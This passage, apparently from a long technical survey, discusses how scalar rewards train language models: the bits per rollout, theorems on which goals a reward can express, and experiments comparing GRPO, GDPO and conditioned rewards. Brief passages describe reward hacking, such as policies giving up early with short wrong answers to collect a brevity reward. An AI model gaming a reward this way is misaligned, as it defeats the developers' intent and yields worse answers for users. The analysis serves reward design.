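At a 1% pass rate, a success provides 6.6 bits because it is so rare, but 99 rollouts in 100 are failures that provide about 0.014 bits each. The last column also assumes that someone else supplies the answer. As the blog post *sft v rl* (2025) notes, a developer who has to find it by sampling needs about 100 rollouts at this pass rate, which brings the information per rollout back below a tenth of a bit.

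Thinking Machines made the broader claim that policy-gradient learning absorbs a roughly constant number of bits per episode, however long the episode and however large the model. (An episode here is one rollout.) The argument treats the reward function $R$ as unknown and asks how much an update reveals about it. Apart from the advantage, the update $G$ depends only on the policy and the response, so everything it reveals about the reward comes through the advantage. Multiplying the advantage by a long list of numbers cannot add information about the reward, and so

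$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv}).$$

The left side is the information the update adds about the reward function, given the training so far. The right side is the entropy of the advantage, which is at most $\log_2 B$ bits if the advantage can take $B$ values. The gradient's many entries come from the model and the response. This answers an objection researchers raised online, that a gradient with so many entries must contain more than one bit.

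Thinking Machines' own run on mathematics used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, which it counted as 320,000 bits at one bit per rollout. That count may be too high. *sft v rl* analyses a toy task in which each answer is a single symbol and only one symbol is right. In that task, $K$ rollouts of one problem give at most $\log_2(K+1)$ bits, because duplicate answers add no information and at most one distinct answer can be correct. For 32 rollouts that is about 5 bits per problem, which would reduce the total to about 50,000 bits.

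The number is smaller still when divided by the tokens in a rollout. The Oxford post gives a figure of over 10,000 tokens per attempt for long reasoning problems and a guess of a million for the hardest agent tasks of 2025, so each token yields less than a ten-thousandth of a bit in the first case and less than a millionth in the second. The post also estimates that predicting the next token of ordinary text yields about 3 bits per token for most of training.

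The best-known version of this complaint comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who described reinforcement learning as "sucking supervision through a straw" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He explained that a minute or more of work produces one final number, which training then spreads across the whole attempt. The image covers both the shortage of information and the poor credit assignment. A person who solves a problem, by contrast, reviews which parts went well, he said. He also said that the earlier approach, imitating people, was much worse.

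Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* borrows the straw metaphor and adds the example of a judge scoring a cake. The judge likes the ganache and wants far more cherries, but writes down only "4/5". The baker learns that this cake beat one that scored 3, but must bake many more to find out that the judge wants more cherries.

### Whether the missing bits matter

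*STRIDE* (2026), which proposes training with written feedback on each step of a solution, argues that a pass/fail reward cannot show where or why a mistake occurred because it carries at most one bit. This is true of a single rollout, but training uses thousands of rollouts, and the information from their rewards accumulates.

Even the missing verdicts partly come back. Let $c_i$ be 1 if a response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be the criterion's weight. Then

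$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i c_i\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[c_i].$$

The left side is the average direction of an update that uses only the total. The right side is what a developer would get by computing a separate update for each criterion and adding them with the same weights. The two are equal, at least without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. So a model trained only on the total does eventually learn to give the right dose, if responses with the right dose score higher on average. But using only the total adds noise. A response with the right dose may still get a negative advantage because it failed three other criteria, so it takes many responses for the benefit of the right dose to show.

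The update may not need many bits anyway. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with GRPO and a pass/fail reward, but adjusted only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. The run used 7,500 problems, four rollouts per problem and three passes through the data, for a total of 90,000 rollouts. The pass/fail rewards therefore supplied at most 90,000 bits, hundreds of times what the 13 numbers can hold. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised accuracy to only 83%.

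Morris and colleagues explain the difference by noting that, across many samples, features that help solve the problem keep appearing with reward, while irrelevant ones appear with and without it and cancel out. A worked solution has no reward to separate the two, so the model has to learn the phrasing along with the method. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes a similar argument, that a reward's few bits all concern the task.

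The 15-point gain is only 3.6 points in another table in the paper, which takes its baseline from earlier work with a different set-up. That table puts the untrained model at 88.2% on the same test and the 13-parameter version at 91.8%. But the average over six mathematics tests in that table rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every parameter. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models may already have been trained on similar problems. Llama models needed more parameters for the same result. The experiment is good evidence that a few bits can bring out an ability the model mostly has, but much weaker evidence about behaviour the model hardly ever produces.

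The speculative post on information inefficiency makes the same distinction with older systems. Programs that learned Atari games from scratch had to get everything from the reward, and they needed far more play than a person does. Developers of language models avoid this problem by first training on text that resembles the behaviour they want. The Oxford post suggests that a shortage of bits will probably produce narrow models instead, which excel at the tasks they trained on but gain little elsewhere.

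A critique contains more bits than a score, but most of them may be useless. Thinking Machines estimates that typical text contains about one bit per token for a language model, so a 40-token critique has about 40 bits, while the verdicts on all seven bicarbonate criteria contain at most 7. Some of the extra bits only encode wording, such as the choice between "too high" and "excessive". Luo and colleagues list "I'm so happy" among the comments that are hard to turn into a number, but a policy could learn little more from that comment than from a high score.

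Other bits in a critique are very useful. Suppose the right dose is 150 mEq, and the policy recommends it in only one response out of a hundred. A critique that names the right dose supplies about 6.6 bits, while a pass/fail check of the dose supplies 0.08 bits on average. The critique's advantage comes from the correction, so a long critique without one might be no better than a score.

Giving more than one reward per response could also help. If every token gets its own yes/no reward, the most information the rewards can carry rises from one bit per response to one bit per token, as *sft v rl* shows. The limit that Thinking Machines described therefore depends on how developers give rewards, and the company says it isn't fundamental to reinforcement learning. In the bicarbonate example, developers could give a negative reward to the sentence with the dose without penalizing the correct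 formula.

It would not supply the right dose. The policy would learn to avoid "780" there, and might then try 600 or 400. Stanford AI Lab makes this objection to step-by-step rewards in general, because they locate the error but don't explain it or show how to fix it. In its example, two candidate drug molecules have rewards of 5.04 and 4.24, but the higher-scoring one binds less well to its target because it lacks a chemical group called a basic amine. A chemist who knew this would try adding one, but a lower score on the right part of the molecule would not suggest that change.

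The objection applies to methods that give one number to each token the policy wrote. Hübotter and colleagues compute a number for every token the policy could have written at each position, so "780" can get a negative number and "150" a positive one, even if no rollout contained the right dose.

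## Theoretical arguments over whether one number can express a goal

A total score can omit most of what a judge noticed and still rank every response correctly. Reinforcement learning researchers disagree about whether such a score always exists, and much of this debate predates the training of chatbots on weighted rules.

In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha dates Sutton's hypothesis to 2004. The hypothesis requires more than a number for each outcome, because the numbers must still give the right ranking after they are added up over time and averaged over chance. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues (2021) made a different claim, that perception, language, social skill and the rest of intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their example is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, it might have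 to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company.

Silver and colleagues mostly assume that rewards can express the goals people care about, including weighted combinations of objectives. They give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They respond to the worry that a reward signal carries too little information to learn from by arguing that an agent also learns from everything it observes.

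Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that one number could produce knowledge, imitation and at least basic language. They object to weighted combinations of objectives because these cannot find certain compromises or represent strict priorities. They also point out that an agent trained only on a total has no basis for adapting when priorities change, while one that has learned about each objective separately could switch almost at once. Their evidence from biology is weaker. Animals evolved separate systems for hunger, thirst and pain, but that doesn't establish what one number can express.

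### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for its opinion of a bad poem, and a judge scores each reply for honesty and kindness. The scores here are invented.

| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Equal weights | Weights 0.7, 0.3 | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

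With non-negative weights $w$ and $1-w$, the balanced reply always scores 0.4. The blunt reply scores $w$ and the flattering one $1-w$, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights puts the balanced reply on top. It could win only if its two scores were above 0.5. Vamplew and colleagues describe the general case, in which an option that lies in a dent in the curve of best available trade-offs never gets the highest weighted sum.

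If only the average scores matter, rejecting the balanced reply is correct. A policy that is blunt half the time and flattering half the time averages 0.5 for honesty and 0.5 for kindness, which beats the balanced reply on both. But each poet gets only one reply, and under that policy it is either cruel or false.

A developer who wants the balanced reply can use the lower of the two scores as the reward, or their product, or a rule that gives 1 if both scores reach 0.3 and 0 otherwise. A formula can also give credit for kindness only when a reply is honest enough. These formulas have drawbacks. For example, if the reward is the lower score, raising honesty from 0.4 to 1 gains nothing while kindness stays at 0.4. Still, each formula produces a single number that GRPO can use, so the poem example is an argument against adding the scores rather than against scalar rewards.

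Strict priorities are harder to express in one number. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a search agent, which looks up information before it answers, receives its answer score plus 0.25 times a score for its progress in retrieving information, with both scores ranging from 0 to 1. The bonus is at most 0.25, so a perfect answer always beats a completely wrong one. But the bonus can reverse the ranking of two partly right answers. An answer that scores 0.5 with full retrieval gets 0.75 in total, more than one that scores 0.7 with none. This can't happen if answers can only be right or wrong, so correctness then has strict priority.

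That priority holds between rollouts but not between policies. A policy that is right 90% of the time and earns no bonus averages 0.90, while one that is right 80% of the time and always earns the full bonus averages 1.05. A smaller bonus can still overturn a lead in accuracy, but the lead has to be smaller. If the developer wants the most accurate policy, with retrieval as a tie-breaker, no positive bonus expresses that goal exactly.

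### What a goal must be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, including gambles between outcomes, and start from four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s:

- *Completeness*: for any two outcomes, the goal prefers one or is indifferent. It never leaves them uncompared.
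- *Transitivity*: preferences don't go round in circles.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than a coin flip between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences can be represented by a score whose average ranks every gamble correctly if and only if they satisfy all four conditions. For a chatbot that receives one grade per response, no other conditions are needed, because the score can serve as the reward.

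Completeness is the condition that philosophers are most likely to reject. Bowling and colleagues mention the view that justice and mercy may be incomparable, which is different from being equally good. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas and note that accepting it rules out goals whose parts cannot be compared. A developer can still choose weights for honesty and kindness. The weights will then decide cases that the developer's values left open, and the policy will learn those decisions as firmly as anything else.

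People's choices often violate these conditions, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal differs from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That distinction is philosophically fair, but it is less useful to a developer who fits a reward model to annotators' choices.

Independence fails for a goal that companies might well have. Suppose a company wants the most helpful model it can get, provided that no more than 1% of responses are unsafe. (Bowling and colleagues use a more abstract example of the same problem.)

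| Policy | Average helpfulness | Unsafe responses | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1% | Yes |
| B | 0.90 | 2% | No |
| Half A, half refusals | 0.30 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Half B, half refusals | 0.45 | 1% | Yes |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the 1% limit. If half of all requests go to a model that refuses everything, both mixtures are within the limit and the one with B is more helpful, so the company prefers that one. A ranking by average reward cannot reverse like this. If A has a higher average than B, it still does after each is mixed half and half with the same third model. No way of scoring individual responses can fix this, because the limit applies to the policy as a whole.

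In practice, a developer can penalise unsafe responses and adjust the penalty during training until such responses are rare enough. Each update still uses one number per response, but the formula for that number changes as the policy changes.

### When the grader sees only one step

The reward hypothesis refers to a sum of rewards because agents traditionally receive one at every step, such as each move in a game. A *Markov reward* depends only on the agent's current situation and what it does there. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal must meet a fifth condition before Markov rewards can express it. Roughly, adding the same experience before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them, but it must do so by the same factor for every pair of futures and must not change which future is better.

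The factor is a second number that weights later rewards against earlier ones. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) makes a similar point about goals that disregard the past. Simply adding up the rewards is enough for these goals only under an extra condition, and otherwise the agent also needs a reward multiplier.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give simple goals that no Markov reward expresses. One is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. The reason is easier to see with spelling. Suppose a text contains two words that can each have a British or an American spelling, and only consistency matters. A Markov reward gives $b_1$ or $a_1$ for the first word and $b_2$ or $a_2$ for the second. For both consistent versions to get the top score $M$,

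$$b_1 + b_2 = M \quad\text{and}\quad a_1 + a_2 = M.$$

The two inconsistent versions score $b_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 + b_2$. These scores also add up to $2M$, so at least one of them is $M$ or more.

A grader that reads the whole text can avoid this problem by giving a reward of 1 for consistent spelling. Even a reward for each word would work if it could depend on the words before it. The theorem is therefore a problem for rewards that judge each step in isolation, but much less of one for a grade given to a complete response. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples concerns what an agent would do in a place it can never reach. Bowling and colleagues don't count a difference in behavior there as a difference in goals, since it never affects what happens.

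Abel and colleagues also generated random goals, each defined as a set of acceptable policies, in small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the goals but not all. They found efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or show that none exists. Their theorems do not address how a reward affects learning. In one small experiment, though, an agent on a grid of a dozen squares learned an acceptable policy faster from a reward constructed this way than from the usual reward for reaching the goal. The researchers had expected this because the constructed reward contains a lot of knowledge about which policies are acceptable.

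### Averages, risk and possibility

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) look at three families of goals, and their result for several objectives appears to contradict the poem example. They prove that if a Markov reward can express a combination of objectives, a weighted sum can too. Apart from trivial cases, no Markov reward can express the goal of maximising the worst of several objectives, strict priorities among them, or limits like the company's 1%.

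There is no contradiction, because Skalse and Abate take the lower value at a different step than a grader does. They first average each objective over everything a policy does and then take the lower average. A grader takes the lower score for each response, and training averages the results. The coin-flipping poetry critic gets 0.5 by their method, since both averages are 0.5, and 0 by the grader's, since every reply fails at least one objective. Their theorem covers goals about a policy's averages, so a developer can still use the lower score as a reward for individual responses.

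The theorem resembles one in economics by John Harsanyi. He argued in 1955 that if a group's preferences satisfy the four conditions, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Both results rely on averaging utility over chance outcomes, which requires independence, so anyone who rejects independence can reject both.

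Skalse and Abate also say that a reward expresses a goal only if it ranks every policy correctly, including the bad ones. A weaker test would only require the reward to make one chosen policy the best. A Markov reward can always do that if the policy always takes the same action in the same situation. They prefer the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to be right about the mediocre ones that training does find. This seems the right choice for language models.

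Skalse and Abate's second family of goals involves aversion to risk. They compare a policy that reliably earns a total reward of 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person might prefer the sure 5. Comparing the average square root of the total would express this preference, since $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and half of $\sqrt{11}$ is about 1.66. They prove that, in general, no Markov reward has totals equal to the square roots of another reward's totals.

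They mention an exception where paths only branch and never rejoin, but consider it unimportant because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to construct the reward. Text generation fits this exception, because every new token leads to a text that no other path reaches. The grade usually comes at the end, so a developer who wants caution can take its square root without knowing anything else about the environment.

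Skalse and Abate's third family of goals concerns what an agent *could* do. One example is that an agent should always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it ever does. For an agent working on a company's servers, this might mean never deleting the last copy of anything. A developer could work out which actions are irreversible in any one environment and penalise them, but they prove that no ordinary reward does this correctly in every environment. The reward they define for such goals is still a single number, but it takes the workings of the environment as an extra input. A judge that understood the servers could supply this reward.

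### The argument from reasons

Complaints about scalar rewards for language models seldom mention independence or Markov rewards. They concern the loss of meaning. Luo and colleagues and Stanford AI Lab make versions of the complaint, mostly to argue that scores are wasteful. People sometimes draw a stronger conclusion, that scores cannot teach *higher-order behaviour*, which depends on reasons or on weighing several criteria in context. The argument for it has three premises:

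1. Good judgements contain reasons.
2. The update receives a number and none of the reasons.
3. Higher-order behaviour depends on reasons.

The premise about judgements is usually true of careful ones, but a judge's reasons can be wrong, and keeping them preserves its mistakes as well as its insights. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on written critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, even when they are incorrect. A numerical reward can also be wrong.

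The judge's reasons don't enter the policy gradient, but they do affect the scores. A judge that scores answers based on why 780 mEq of bicarbonate is dangerous will mark down that dose, 700 mEq, and the advice to "correct the whole deficit at once", but it may accept a fast correction for a patient who needs one. Over many rollouts the scores vary with these reasons, so the policy is trained on them without receiving them as text. A policy can also receive text during a rollout. A programming agent that sees an error message before its next attempt has the full message as input, and a pass/fail reward at the end can teach it to use such messages. Silver and colleagues gave this answer about observations.

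"Depends on reasons" may mean that the right response changes with the relevant facts, as the right dose of a drug does. A judge can reward responses that change in this way, because it sees the prompt as well as the response. The phrase may also mean that the learner has to be told the reasons. The argument requires this second meaning, so it also requires that the reasons can reach the policy only through feedback.

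For a pretrained language model this is often false, because its training data included medical textbooks and many arguments about tact. Luo and colleagues argue for training on written feedback because language models already understand it. But that understanding also supports the case for scalar rewards. A model that understands the comment "too harsh" can presumably already distinguish harsh replies from tactful ones, and a number may be enough to make it produce the tactful ones more often. The reflection that appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose rewards covered only accuracy and format, is compatible with this.

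The premise is much more plausible when the reason is new to the model. Suppose a hospital limits first doses to 100 mEq because its infusion pumps are faulty, which the model could not have learned from a textbook. A judge that knows about the pumps marks down larger doses, and after enough rollouts the policy may learn to stay under 100. But a policy that had learned to treat the hospital's patients as unusually frail could earn the same scores. Once the hospital replaces the pumps, the two explanations imply different doses. The past scores don't favour either one, whereas a sentence of written feedback could have identified the pumps as the reason.

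Adding training prompts that mentioned working pumps would distinguish the two explanations if the judge scored those cases accordingly, whereas more rollouts of the same kind would not. So the reward could already express the right behaviour, but the available cases were not enough to teach it. This is a serious problem when developers cannot foresee which cases matter.

### Written feedback as a scalar reward

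Luo and colleagues' own mathematics supports this distinction. Their method trains a policy to produce responses that would earn a given comment, such as praise for code that is correct, efficient and compact. Call that comment $c^+$. The ideal policy they aim for is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, c^+) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c^+ \mid x, y),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $p(c^+ \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the judge would make this comment about response $y$. Suppose the starting model writes a clumsy program 90% of the time and a neat one 10% of the time, and the comment has a 10% chance of following the clumsy program and a 90% chance of following the neat one. Both products are 0.09, so the ideal policy writes each program half the time.

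Luo and colleagues argue against scalar rewards, but they show that this policy is also the best one for a scalar reward, $\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)$, combined with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Nobody can compute this reward for human feedback, because people write comments but don't report how likely they were to write them. Luo and colleagues therefore train on responses paired with comments. Conditioning the trained model on a different comment changes the target without new training. A single fixed reward doesn't allow this flexibility, which resembles what Vamplew and colleagues wanted from separate objectives.

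The argument for written feedback is stronger when it is about speed. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) has a language model revise a piece of text, such as a prompt or the written formula of a molecule, using accumulated critiques, without changing the model's parameters. According to Stanford AI Lab, the method needed on average 3.8 times fewer simulated binding tests in the search for drug molecules than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning program built for that purpose. A numerical score still measured which molecules were good, but the written feedback on their chemical properties helped the model find them sooner.

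Stanford AI Lab also cites a theoretical result by Du and colleagues that reinforcement learning can need exponentially more samples than imitating an expert, even when the learner can represent the value of every action exactly. This result concerns how many samples learning takes, whereas the theorems of Bowling, Abel and Skalse concern whether a scalar reward can express a goal. It describes the worst case, and a pretrained policy that already succeeds at a task one time in ten starts from a much better position.

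## Experiments that keep the rules and change how the scores are combined

A developer who suspects that the weighted sum is the problem can test this fairly easily by keeping the rules and the judge and changing only how the scores are turned into a policy update. Several groups published such experiments in 2026. Almost all of their methods still give the policy one number per rollout, so the results are about how to combine criteria, not whether a single number is enough.

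### Normalising each criterion before adding

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in how GRPO handles summed rewards. Suppose a response can earn a point for each of two yes/no criteria, and the policy writes two responses to a prompt. Their totals might be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. GRPO subtracts the mean of the totals and divides by their standard deviation, so in all three cases the worse response gets −1 and the better one +1. Liu and colleagues argue that a response should be reinforced more strongly when it meets both criteria and the other meets neither than when it does better on only one criterion.

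Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises the scores for each criterion within the group and only then adds them up:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}(r_{1k}, \ldots, r_{Gk})}{\text{std}(r_{1k}, \ldots, r_{Gk})}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the score of response $i$ on criterion $k$. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of criteria. Without that step, some runs failed to converge.

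| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO before the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |

Liu and colleagues get ±0.71 where the table has ±1 because they divide by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation. GDPO gives the middle case advantages twice as large as the others, but so does GRPO if it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With two responses, GDPO's advantages are twice those of this undivided GRPO.

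The methods differ in larger groups, but the three-response example that Liu and colleagues give does not show this when the criteria have equal weights. The first two responses meet only criterion 1 and the third meets only criterion 2, so the scores are (1, 1, 0) for criterion 1 and (0, 0, 1) for criterion 2. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here. It does for each criterion separately, with (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) for criterion 1 and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41) for criterion 2, but these cancel when added with equal weights because the scores for criterion 2 are one minus those for criterion 1.

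The plain-language summary of *GDPO* for ICML has a similar problem. Its example of the collapse is an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one, which GRPO can score identically. If the group contains only those two responses, GDPO also gives both zero.

GDPO does break some ties. Suppose that, of four responses, response 1 meets only criterion 1, responses 2 and 3 meet only criterion 2, and response 4 meets neither. GRPO treats the first three alike. GDPO gives +0.73 to response 1, +0.42 to responses 2 and 3, and −1.58 to response 4. Response 1 scores highest because fewer responses met criterion 1 than criterion 2.

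GDPO divides each criterion's scores by their standard deviation, which has the same effect as dividing the criterion's weight by that number. The total is therefore still a weighted sum, but the weights change from prompt to prompt. In a group of eight responses, a criterion that one or seven of them meet counts about 1.5 times as much as a criterion that four meet. Whether a rare success or a rare failure deserves the extra weight depends on the criterion.

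*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that responses with equal totals don't in general get equal advantages under this kind of normalisation, though the three-response example is an exception. *LightningRL* (2026) measures the effect with a "Collapse Ratio", the share of pairs of responses in a group whose advantages are nearly the same, and finds that normalising each reward separately reduces it substantially. In the code on NVIDIA's *GDPO* page, GDPO only moves the addition to a later line, so both versions still end with one advantage per response.

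### What GDPO achieved in training

Liu and colleagues first tried GDPO on tool calling, where a model chooses a function and fills in its parameters. One reward was 1 for output with the required structure and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3 depending on how closely the call matched the correct one. The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four rollouts per question, repeated each run five times, and tested the results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool calling.

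| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GRPO without the division never learned the format, although its correctness reward rose about as high as GDPO's and the two methods look equally good with two responses. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, so it can easily outweigh the format reward in a plain sum, while GDPO puts the two on the same scale. GRPO wasn't tested with the rewards rescaled by hand, so the comparison can't show whether GDPO did better because it made finer distinctions or because it gave the format more weight.

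This problem doesn't arise in the mathematics experiments because both rewards were 0 or 1. One was for a correct answer and the other for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem and tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. GRPO's leads were all under one point. For example, on AMC, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B scored 85.2% with GRPO and 84.3% with GDPO. GDPO's biggest lead was 6.3 points, for the smallest model on AIME, a harder competition.

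On AIME, however, both methods left all three models less accurate than they had been before training:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

Part of this results from training the models to give shorter answers. Between 71% and 92% of the untrained models' AIME answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 2% to 11% after GRPO and 0.1% to 6.5% after GDPO. GDPO had fewer over-long answers in all 15 comparisons, so the length results favour it more consistently than the accuracy results do.

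In a programming experiment with two rewards, training with GDPO gave test pass rates 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than training with GRPO on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO led to fewer bugs and fewer responses over the length limit.

Other groups found smaller and less consistent gains. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) used the same tool-calling training data with a newer version of the leaderboard. GDPO beat GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 33.8% to 32.6%, but lost with the 3-billion-parameter one, 35.6% to 36.3%. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of a Qwen programming model on a sum of seven rewards. The average scores of GDPO and GRPO on four benchmarks were within 0.2 points of each other at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the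 largest. In *What Broke & Why*, a self-published book about training on one or a few graphics cards, Verma (2026) calls GDPO "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed", though one practitioner's runs are weak evidence.

Hu and colleagues' own method, CorrGRPO, beat GDPO at all four model sizes, averaging 51.5% against 48.9% for the largest model. GRPO's divisor, the standard deviation of the total reward, depends mostly on whichever rewards vary the most. CorrGRPO replaces it with one that depends only on how strongly the rewards correlate. All the responses in a group share the divisor, so this changes how strongly the group affects the policy but doesn't break any ties between responses. If ties had been the main obstacle in these programming tasks, GDPO should have beaten CorrGRPO.

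### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Developers usually express priorities through weights. Using the 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues tested whether this works by keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length. They then replaced the length reward with a *conditioned reward*, which a response earned only if it was both short and correct. The figures below are averages over the five mathematics benchmarks, from the appendix to *GDPO*.

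| Who earns the length reward | Its weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| | 0.5 | 68.7% | 0.9% | 68.6% | 0.5% |
| | 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| Short correct answers only | 1 | 68.3% | 10.7% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| | 0.5 | 70.4% | 17.1% | 70.8% | 12.3% |
| | 0.25 | 70.6% | 20.2% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

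The untrained model was 68.0% accurate and exceeded the length limit 54.2% of the time. Halving the weight on the ordinary length reward changed almost nothing. Conditioning the reward had a large effect, and lowering the weight then made the model exceed the limit more often, as a developer would expect.

Liu and colleagues explain that a model will maximise an easy reward almost regardless of its weight. In GRPO, the normalisation can also cancel the weight. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, their total rewards differ only in the length reward, and dividing by the standard deviation removes its weight. A length weight of 0.5 or 0.01 then gives exactly the same advantages as a weight of 1. The same happens when all 16 are right, so the weight matters only in groups with both right and wrong answers. GDPO doesn't cancel the weight this way, but its results hardly changed either, so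 the cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

With equal weights, a short wrong answer earned as much as a long correct one, so a policy that couldn't solve a problem could still earn a point by giving up early. Making the reward for brevity conditional on correctness removes this incentive, because wrong answers then earn nothing.

At the lower weights, conditioning raised GRPO's accuracy by about two points, more than switching from GRPO to GDPO did. The paper's main text concludes that the looser length limit did not improve GRPO's accuracy, which is true at a weight of 1 but not at the lower weights. For a developer with one hard criterion and one easy one, changing what earns the reward looks at least as valuable as changing the algorithm.

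A conditioned reward can still give a correct answer a negative advantage, because advantages are calculated relative to the other answers' rewards. If three answers are short and correct and a fourth is long and correct, the fourth has the lowest total reward and gets an advantage of −1.73. *DRPO*, a NeurIPS paper, identifies this as the reason that length rewards reduce accuracy, and its method normalises the rewards of correct answers only against each other. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this cut response length by 77% and performance by 1.1%, compared with 68% and 4.3% for the next-best method.

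Rubrics can use the same device to stop easy criteria from offsetting a critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the option of scoring a group of criteria as a single item that counts only if all of them hold. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them. In the bicarbonate example, that rule would give zero reward to a response with the wrong dose, however good its explanation.

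*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a gentler version. It graphs the dependencies between criteria and adjusts each score according to the criteria it depends on before computing the reward. Verma also found that a linear combination of rewards encouraged reward hacking, and recommends making the other rewards depend on correctness.

### When the total rises and a criterion falls

Training can raise the total reward while one of its components gets worse. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) call this *cross-objective interference*. They trained three small Qwen models on mathematics problems with pass/fail rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared seven established ways of combining objectives. These included fixed weights, adaptive weights, penalties for missing a target, and a method that concentrates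 on the worst-performing objective. Each of the seven produced interference on some models. With one method, accuracy fell quickly as answers became short and clear, while another kept accuracy high but did little for conciseness and clarity.

A simple rule predicts which way a criterion will move. Let $s(y)$ be the total score of response $y$, let $\bar{s}$ be the policy's average total, and let $\eta$ be a small step size. An idealised update makes high-scoring responses more likely in proportion to their lead over the average:

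$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \approx p(y)\,\bigl[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\bigr]$$

To find the new average for criterion $m$, multiply each response's new probability by its score $r_m(y)$ and add up the results. The change from the old average is

$$\eta \sum_y p(y)\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\,r_m(y) = \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s).$$

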